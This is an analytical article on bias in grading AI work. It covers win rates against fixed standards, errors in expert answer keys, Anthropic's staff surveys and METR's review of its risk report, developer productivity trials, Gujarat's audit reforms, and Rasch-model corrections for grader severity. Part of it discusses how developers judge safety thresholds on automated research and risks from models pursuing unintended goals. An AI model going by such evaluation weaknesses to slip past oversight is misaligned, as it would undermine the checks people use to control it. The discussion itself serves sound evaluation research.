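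However, removing the charting task does affect how to read the result, because a test that drops whatever AI can already do will keep producing low scores even if the graders are perfectly fair. The Remote Labor Index likewise left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Neither score estimates how much of a whole job AI can do.

### Winning comparisons and failing the standard

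A high win rate and a pass rate of zero can both be accurate. Suppose an AI's reports deserve an average of 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical colleague's first drafts all deserve a 6. The AI's report is better about 84% of the time. If the pass mark is 9, all of the colleague's drafts fail and only about 2% of the AI's reports pass, so the AI would most likely pass none of the tasks in an 11-task test.

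Harsh grading lowers an AI's pass rate, but it doesn't change how often the AI beats a rival graded just as harshly. Suppose the correct pass mark is 8 and 16% of the AI's reports deserve to pass, but the graders take a point off everything. The AI still wins 84% of the comparisons, because its rival loses a point too. Its pass rate falls to 2%, and the chance that it passes none of 11 tasks rises from 15% to 78%. The law professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues' were only comparing answers, so their choices don't show that the AI's answers would have met a fixed standard. Developers who survey their own staff often ask whether the AI meets a fixed standard, with no human work for comparison.

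If graders stay equally severe, changes in a pass rate are more reliable than its level. In this example, one point of severity changes the pass rate by about as much as the whole improvement on the Remote Labor Index since launch. Grading is unlikely to explain that improvement if the graders' instructions and training stayed the same. But the newer agents also had better software around their models, which may account for some of the improvement.

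The launch results for both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index included GPT-5. Its win rate on GDPval was 39%, and it completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects acceptably. The two tests differed in both their standards and their work. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for the GDPval tasks. GDPval's requests also included most of what a worker needed to know, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of that context.

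A fixed standard isn't always the harder one to meet. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review the GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic. If the work that won was also acceptable, then at most:

*0.61 × 0.29 = 18%*

of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, although it lost about 61% of its comparisons. The rating categories referred to "the model completion", so these reviewers apparently knew which work was the AI's and still considered most of it usable.

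### Mistakes that look like bias

Graders may also mark correct work wrong because the human answer they compare it with contains an error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, all supplied by experts. The researchers graded AI systems by comparing their final answers with the experts', mostly as numbers, so a grader's dislike of AI prose could hardly have affected the result.

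At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it had. The researchers consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers to all of those problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem's solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

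Errors in the experts' solutions matter more as AI improves. Suppose 6% of the solutions are wrong. If an AI answers half the problems correctly, about 53% of its answers will appear wrong, and about one in 18 of those will actually be correct. If it answers 98% correctly, about 8% will appear wrong, and three in four of those will actually be correct. A professional who graded a very capable system in good faith from a faulty solution would look prejudiced against it.

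In GDPval, an error in the human deliverable counts against the human if the grader notices it. A grader who makes the same error won't notice it, and may fault the AI for not making it. The remedy is to have another expert recheck disputed cases, but rechecking only one kind of verdict creates a new bias. Professionals who reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval judged its work better than the human's in 23% of their ratings. Counting those cases as wins would be a mistake, because professionals often disagree, and a review of GPT-5's wins would probably have reversed some of them too. Rechecking only the failures was less risky in physics, because an AI is very unlikely to match an expert's numerical answer by luck.

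### A checklist for readers

1. Find out who graded the work: people from the occupation, trained workers from outside it, or an AI model. The same benchmark may use different graders in different reports.
2. Check whether the graders knew which work was the AI's. If the test was blind, look for a guess test taken after the grading.
3. See whether the AI had to beat a person's work or meet a fixed standard. For a fixed standard, ask how often people's own work meets it with the same graders.
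4. Find the share of ties before treating 50% as parity.
5. Lower the AI's log-odds by 0.30, then raise them by the same amount. If either change reverses the conclusion, treat the result as too close to call without evidence that the blinding worked.
6. Ask whether anyone rechecked both the passes and the failures, including the human answers.
7. Note which tasks the researchers left out and which models they tested, with dates.

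## Reading judgements by a developer's own staff and paid evaluators

Once a model passes a test, the test can no longer show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded. The company had built a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't replace an AI researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one task, making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with the help of experimental software. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The company explained in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had based its decision mainly on a survey of its own staff.

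Staff use new models on real projects before most outsiders can, and they know what a researcher's job involves beyond short, well-defined tasks. But they also have a stake in the result, which can bias their judgements in either direction. A high estimate of how much the model speeds up their work makes the product look good, while a high estimate on a safety threshold can lead to burdensome restrictions. In February the threshold was whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy required the company to describe the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and to explain how it had reduced them. Staff might also have a personal reason to answer no, because a model that can replace a junior colleague may soon be able to replace them.

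Anthropic had already weakened one of these incentives. When it released the previous model, it promised to write a report of this kind for every more capable model, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement. It would therefore do much of the extra work whatever the staff answered.

### Sixteen employees and one question

In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those last five respondents. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and its summary gave the result as 0 of 16.

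Anthropic had a reason to ask the five again, since several seemed to have contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But the company described no similar check on the other eleven. It would therefore have messaged someone who answered "likely" because they imagined too easy a threshold, but not someone who answered "unlikely" because they imagined too hard a one.

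If Anthropic's explanation is right, nearly a third of the respondents gave an answer that they didn't hold on reflection, so the question was evidently easy to misread. Suppose each of the eleven had a 10% chance of misreading it in the other direction. The chance that at least one of them did is:

*1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69%*

Anthropic's risk report used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five staff members Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but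 the person still didn't answer no. The accurate result after the follow-ups was 15 people who thought replacement unlikely and one who hadn't answered.

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem than the follow-ups. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as 16 who each put it at 1%, but only the 1% estimates would support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

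The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included the term ASL-4, Anthropic's name for its next level of safety precautions, and staff read in the opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this a minor issue. Five people gave the less convenient answer even though the survey evidently wasn't anonymous (Anthropic knew whom to contact), which is some evidence against strong self-censorship, at least on the form.

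METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give answers that imply low risk in follow-up conversations with the people running the survey than in the survey itself. It had no reason to expect that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone in this case, but it saw only Anthropic's summaries of them.

A developer could test how much the framing matters by telling a random half of its staff that a survey will inform a safety decision and the other half that it will inform product planning, then asking both the same question about replacement. It would need about 60 people in each group to reliably distinguish 10% answering "likely" from 30%.

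The sample was small. Even if 0 of 16 is the right count, as many as 17% of similar staff could hold the opposite view. If the first answers are right, the share is between about 14% and 56%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges but wouldn't correct a mistake the respondents shared. METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effects on their work, and doubted even more that they could predict what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

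Survey results also depend on which staff take part. Earlier Anthropic surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. This one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance, who gave lower estimates of how much AI helped them. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and hoped to survey a wider range of staff.

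METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. Those months of use came after the release, so they support Anthropic's conclusion but not its decision to rely on the survey in February.

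### Staff judgements about later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

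The apparent jump in the published results, from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, comes from the follow-ups. Before any follow-up, the results were 5 of 16 and 5 of 18. The options differed somewhat between the surveys, and both samples are too small to rule out a real change. But Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 on nearly all the research tasks that Anthropic reported for both, so if the surveys had captured the improvement, the second should have produced more positive first answers.

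By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model reaches the new one if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview hadn't reached it, mainly because in daily use the model didn't seem close to replacing those staff. The company described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, based on talking to employees and observing their work. It admitted that this basis was hard to show to outsiders.

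Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 included no staff survey in its evidence on automated research. Anthropic still relied most on daily use to conclude that the model couldn't replace researchers. It had added a test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. An AI grader then compares the answer with the actual cause. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, quotes scores from 50.3% to 62.8% for three Anthropic models.

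CoBench depends less on opinion than a survey does, because the engineers had already found the cause of each problem. The 85% is still Anthropic's own estimate, and finding the cause of a fault is only part of a researcher's job. The card also doesn't report how many staff disagreed with the company's view, whereas the February survey, despite its faults, showed that five of the 16 had first given a different answer.

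### A fourfold gain in productivity

The April system card also reported a separate survey, in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4×. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, so answers of 2×, 2× and 16× have a geometric mean of 4×, even though two of the three people reported only a doubling. Anthropic didn't publish the question's wording or the number of respondents. METR (2026) later described the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

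Anthropic argued that the fourfold gain its staff reported did not amount to dramatic acceleration. Faster staff still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, so the company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress by speeding up staff would take a gain about ten times as large as the one they reported.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, responds to the figure in detail. It asks readers to imagine that Anthropic's employees lost all AI assistance but could do everything faster, including meetings and thinking, and to estimate how much faster they would have to work for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. The author's best guess, held with low confidence, was about 1.55×. The author believed that well-informed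 Anthropic employees would also give an estimate closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

Both numbers could be right, because "productivity" can mean several things. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one day that would have taken four days by hand. The work went four times as fast, but if the engineer would never have spent four days on that chart, the company hasn't gained three days of useful work. An honest report of the speedup will still mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of useful work gained.

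The conversion from productivity to progress is at least as uncertain as the survey. Redwood's author assumes roughly this relationship:

*speed of AI research = speed of staff^0.55 × computing power^0.45*

With computing power unchanged, staff who work four times as fast would make research about 2.15 times as fast. The author attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so:

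*overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8*

For a 1.55-fold gain in staff speed, the same calculation makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. To double overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, while Anthropic's figures imply about 40 times. The author also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for the speed of staff. A fourfold gain would then make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, which could put the model well below Anthropic's threshold or just above it.

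Anthropic's staff gave a figure that makes the product look good, and the company converted it into one that keeps the model below a safety threshold. Self-interest at each step would produce this pattern, but so would honest people if staff reported the speed of individual tasks and computing power really was the bottleneck. Outsiders could check the second explanation if Anthropic published the survey question and the assumptions behind the conversion.

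In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company looked into these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

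### Estimated and measured speed

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them even when they have no stake in the answer. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

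As far as is known, the programmers didn't work for the companies whose tools they were using, and METR paid them $150 an hour whatever the result. They may have overestimated the time saved because waiting for an AI feels like less effort than writing code, so the time seems shorter. Whatever the cause, a large overestimate by an AI developer's staff wouldn't in itself be evidence that their jobs or shares had biased them.

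METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

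METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also made people choosier. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but its trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

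It would be a mistake to correct Anthropic's 4× by the error in the first trial, because the tools, the people and probably the question were different. The size of the error is still a useful comparison. The developers' tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, while they believed the figure was about 0.79, so they overstated their speed by a factor of:

*1.19 ÷ 0.79 = 1.5*

An error of the same proportion would reduce 4× to about 2.7×. Reaching Redwood's 1.55× would take a larger error or a difference in what people meant by productivity.

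METR tried to separate those meanings when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. For March 2025, respondents estimated a median gain in value of 1.3 times, although the trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

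The largest claims were the least reliable. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the finished work of two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two others and couldn't judge another two. It thought the remaining person really was getting a lot of work out of AI, though more in quantity than in value.

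METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly toward thinking this made them more accurate, though it says they may have overcorrected or their work may suit AI less well. They might also have a different kind of stake, because METR is known for showing that people exaggerate AI's benefits, and this could make its staff reluctant to report a large benefit themselves.

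METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers themselves. A manager can compare several people's output and doesn't have to judge their own. But a manager who argued for buying the tools, or who has promised faster results because of them, also has a reason to rate them favourably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

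### Outside evaluators and their access

An outside evaluator has no product to sell, but often needs the developer's cooperation to do the work. METR disclosed the terms of its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report in an appendix. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and summaries of the conversations with the five staff members. Without these, METR couldn't have discovered the leading wording or the missing answer.

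In return, METR was bound by a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR described as part of a trial arrangement. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive details.

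A veto can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer invites ten reviews, of which seven are favorable and three critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, seven of them favorable. Anthropic's agreement partly guarded against this by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced a review that never appeared, people could have asked why. Anthropic also did not use the veto to block METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

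Pressure to keep a developer's goodwill is harder to see from outside. METR's review doesn't mention payment, but an evaluator can depend on access as much as on fees. Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, noted that METR had contributed to system cards for both OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2025. METR then reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk that October, another for Opus 4.6, and later the report that used the staff survey. An organisation that wants to see the next model has a reason not to offend its developer. Similarly, auditors in an experiment were a little more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired them.

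METR is unlikely to have softened its judgement heavily, given its criticism. It agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, but it gave reasons that didn't rely on Anthropic's claims, including the model's record in public use.

METR also published two versions of the review. It had shared its objections with Anthropic in March and a draft in April, and Anthropic planned to correct the risk report in response. The original version covers the report as METR received it. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make the corrections, so it omits the finding about the missing answer and rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. The updated version mentions the error only in a footnote and the appendix. METR recommended the original, and publishing both let readers see what Anthropic had changed in response to criticism.

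Outside evaluations can also rest on the staff judgements they seem to confirm. For Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, an interview with one Anthropic staff member, and background information on earlier models. METR found the model weaker at open-ended judgement than at tasks with clear measures of success, and noted that the Anthropic researcher had the same impression. METR's own tests support that finding, but the researcher's opinion isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic's staff had already supplied part of the evidence for it.

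Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of the risk. That description is accurate, but METR had said it wasn't verifying whether the model met any threshold in the company's policies. METR also suspected that staff had overestimated the productivity gain from Mythos Preview, though it hadn't assessed how Anthropic measured the gain. A reader who sees "external testing" in a system card should find out what the evaluator agreed to check, how long it had and how much of its evidence came from the developer.

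Anthropic also tried an AI reviewer for its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, since a Claude model was reviewing its own developer's report. Such a reviewer can search far more material than METR received, but Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and decided what to ask.

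Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an external review of the risk reports, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. A reviewer appointed by the trust would still need Anthropic's documents, but wouldn't owe the job to the managers whose decisions they were checking.

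## Choosing, paying and adjusting graders

Hiring only graders without a conflict of interest would rule out most of the people who can grade professional work. Excluding every lawyer who is threatened by AI or invested in it, for example, would leave mostly people who know less law.

### What expertise is worth

Research funders face a similar problem, because the scientist who best understands a proposal often works in the same area and may want that area to get the money. Li (2017) studied this in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, using grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (more than 100,000, according to Kellogg Insight). Reviewers were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could lead to worse decisions. A chart in the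 American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that funding decisions matched later citations more closely when the reviewers worked in closely related fields and had cited the applicant's work.

Those reviewers had less to lose than a translator whose trade is shrinking, so the balance could differ for threatened graders. The balance also depends on the task. A constant dislike of AI cancels out when lawyers choose between two AI memos, so excluding practicing lawyers from that task loses expertise for little benefit. The case for excluding them is stronger when they compare AI memos with human ones or apply a fixed standard.

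### Four alternatives

Retired professionals can be practical to recruit, and they no longer have a practice to protect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a project in Gujarat, India, that hired recently retired engineers and scientists from the pollution regulator as factory inspectors. They roughly doubled the number of inspections, and the regulator cited the factories they visited more than twice as often as others. But nobody compared their accuracy with that of working inspectors, so the project doesn't show that retirement makes people impartial. Retired lawyers may also miss recent rulings, and a young field has few retired people.

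Experts from adjacent fields are easier to find. A tax lawyer can judge whether a memo on contracts is well argued but may not notice that it relies on the wrong case. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), reviewers in one blinded experiment graded applications more harshly when their own work was closer to the applicant's. Adjacent experts might therefore give higher marks, either because they feel less rivalry or because they notice fewer faults. Their jobs may also be at risk, since a system that can replace contract lawyers could soon replace tax lawyers.

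A panel can instead combine people with opposite stakes. Suppose an AI memo deserves 6.6 out of 10. Lawyers who feel threatened by AI give it 5.8, and lawyers who own shares in the developer give it 6.9. The average is 6.35, still 0.25 too low, because the biases cancel only if they are equal in size. The two marks are more useful as a range, since the deserved grade lies between them if each group leans the way its stake suggests. But this needs twice as many graders, and lawyers who own shares may feel threatened too.

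Grades depend least on who does the grading when they record outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether a cited case exists or a program runs. These checks are easy for some tasks but cover only part of what makes work good. A memo can cite only real cases and still give bad advice. Other outcomes, such as whether a court accepts an argument, take months or years to become known.

For most evaluations, the best compromise is probably to keep practicing experts, add a smaller group of retired ones, and check facts separately. If the two groups disagree about AI work but not about human work, the evaluator knows to check the grades given to AI work for bias.

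### What disclosure does and doesn't fix

To compare graders by their financial stake, an evaluator has to record more than their occupations. The record should include how much of the grader's income comes from work the system could do, whether they have already lost work to AI, who pays them, whether the pay depends on the grades, and whether they hold shares in an AI developer. It should also be dated, because a grader's stake can change, for example when a contract ends. The evaluator should ask these questions well before the grading or after it, to avoid reminding graders of the threat to their livelihoods just as they start to mark.

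Telling readers about graders' financial stakes is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers who had admitted a conflict felt morally free to exaggerate, and had a strategic reason to if they expected people to discount their advice. A later replication also found more biased advice with disclosure, but other experiments found less biased advice in some settings.

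Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have also had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law in 2012 had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

Graders aren't quite like these advisers, because they usually don't know who will read their marks. But a reader can't tell from a note such as "some graders work in the affected profession" whether to add nothing, half a point or two points. A developer could also use the note as an excuse to dismiss any low mark. Recording graders' stakes is most useful when the evaluator measures whether graders whose jobs are threatened react more strongly than others to an AI label, and publishes the result with the grades.

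### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing how people are hired and paid can make their reports more accurate comes from pollution audits in Gujarat. Since 1996, many factories there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. Factories paid about $480 on average, less than it cost to take all the readings properly, so some auditors presumably didn't.

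In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

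Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked factories under both the old and new rules. At factories under the old rules, they found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The new rules cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Factories under the new rules also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

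The improvement doesn't seem to have come from finding more honest auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often under the new rules.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. The researchers also argued that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment of auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more work, and without spot checks an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately.

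Better audits cost more than twice as much, at $1,080 a year per factory instead of $480, including about $180 for spot checks, according to Duflo and colleagues. Gujarat still adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that national rules now require random assignment too. The rules also bar auditors who have financial, family or professional links to a project, and require auditors to sign an undertaking of impartiality.

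### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI grading

Each part of the Gujarat system has an equivalent in AI grading, with its own cost.

| In Gujarat | In AI grading | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Someone other than the developer assigns graders at random within each specialty | Developers can't keep the graders they like, including the good ones |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Several developers or customers pay into a fund, which pays the same whatever the grade | Someone has to run the fund, and companies have to agree to pay |
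| Unannounced checks on 20% of readings | Independent experts regrade a random fifth of the work without seeing the first grade or the source | About 20% more grading time |
| Bonus for accuracy | Bonus for correct answers on items with a known answer | Someone has to create those items and keep them secret |

At Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, 1,000 hours of grading costs $86,000, and rechecking a fifth of it adds $17,200. That total is affordable for a test that will support a major claim. A central fund suits published capability assessments better than training data, because developers usually want to keep their training tasks private. Even with a fund, outside evaluators would still depend on developers for access to models.

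The bonus needs the most care. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, so matching results were good evidence of accuracy. But two lawyers may agree only because they share a prejudice. Spot checks have the same weakness if the second grader has the same stake as the first.

Many of Gujarat's auditors also seem to have known that their readings were false, whereas biased graders probably believe most of their marks are right. The Gujarat rules should therefore work best against deliberate leniency and careless work. They address only the conflict of interest that comes from who pays the grader. A translator paid a flat fee by an independent fund can still lose clients to the system being graded.

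So the comparison supports applying these rules to invested graders, especially outside evaluators whom developers now choose and pay. It gives much less reason to expect the rules to change the marks that threatened graders give.

### Separating severity from source bias

An evaluator can also correct grades after collecting them. The simplest model is:

*grade = quality − severity − source bias (for AI work only) + error*

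Error covers chance variation, such as a tired grader missing a mistake, and source bias here includes any deliberate reduction aimed at AI work.

Suppose a lawyer and a panel of other lawyers mark the same memos, some by people and some by AI, with the sources shown. The lawyer's marks average 0.5 points below the panel's on human work and 1.3 below on AI work. The 0.5 is the lawyer's severity. The remaining 0.8 is the lawyer's source bias relative to the panel:

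*1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8*

If the lawyer gives a memo a 5, the adjusted grade is 5.5 for a human memo and 6.3 for an AI memo.

This works only if the lawyer has marked both kinds of memo, and enough of them. Suppose the gap between the lawyer and the panel varies from memo to memo with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 20 memos of each kind, the standard error of the 0.8 is:

*√(1.2² ÷ 20 + 1.2² ÷ 20) = 0.38*

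The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.54, so adding the full 0.8 to every AI grade would often overcorrect. A common solution is shrinkage, which pulls each grader's estimate toward the group's average, especially when the grader has marked little work. If lawyers' source biases really vary around the panel's average with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best correction is:

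*0.8 × 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.38²) = 0.42*

*PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage to adjust for differences in how the graders who supply human feedback use the rating scale. It argues that pooling everyone's choices without this adjustment fits a reward model to an average grader who doesn't match any real one.

The standard tool for this kind of adjustment is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989 and exam boards can use to allow for strict and lenient markers. It doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. For any two neighboring scores, it gives the log-odds that a grader will choose the higher one:

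*log-odds = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity − threshold*

The threshold measures how hard it is to move from the lower score to the higher one. If quality is 1.5, difficulty 0.2, severity 0.5 and the threshold 0.3, the log-odds of the higher score are 0.5, so the grader chooses it 62% of the time. A grader with zero severity would choose it 73% of the time. The software estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the grades.

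The standard version gives each grader one severity for all work, so it can't represent a lawyer who is harsh only on AI work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic when graders are biased about particular subjects, and that severity can drift during an assessment. An evaluator who suspects source bias should add a separate term for each grader's marks on AI work.

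### Recent uses in AI evaluation

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, show how much adjusting for differences between graders can change a ranking. They reanalyzed 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI project in which 15 trained graders scored summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and above the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its marks from an unusually harsh grader who rarely used the ends of the scale.

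The new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because a model that included the source as a factor couldn't produce estimates. With separate models, a grader who counts as average for one source may count as harsh for another, so comparing the sources is risky. Many summaries also had marks from only one grader. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and recommend three to five graders for each output, with plenty of overlap between them.

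Overlap matters even more for source bias. If one group of lawyers marks only AI memos and another marks only human ones, no statistical model can show whether the AI memos scored low because they were poor or because the first group was harsh.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch approach to ratings of hate speech, placing comments, questions and graders on one scale. When data don't fit the model, researchers in this tradition investigate the data instead of choosing a more flexible model. That is useful here because a model that gives each grader a single severity will fit badly for a grader who is harsh only on AI work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human graders of summaries and another to AI judges. The separate fits show who is strict within each group, but on their own they can't show whether people are stricter than AI.

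A correction can also go out of date. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a grader's state while working can distort their choices, and that the distortion may persist in the reward model. Such a distortion would change with the grader's state, so a fixed correction for each grader would miss it. A contractor who starts grading confident and finishes just after hearing that the contract won't be renewed may need a separate correction for each state.

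### When the whole panel shares the bias

All these models measure graders against one another. *DRIVE-T* (2025) notes that a many-facet Rasch model needs constraints to have a single solution. A common constraint is to set the graders' average severity to zero, and a model that includes source bias needs a similar one. If every lawyer on the panel takes a point off AI work, that deduction becomes part of the model's baseline.

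The arithmetic shows why more grades wouldn't help. Let the panel's shared penalty be *c*:

*quality − (source bias + c) = (quality − c) − source bias*

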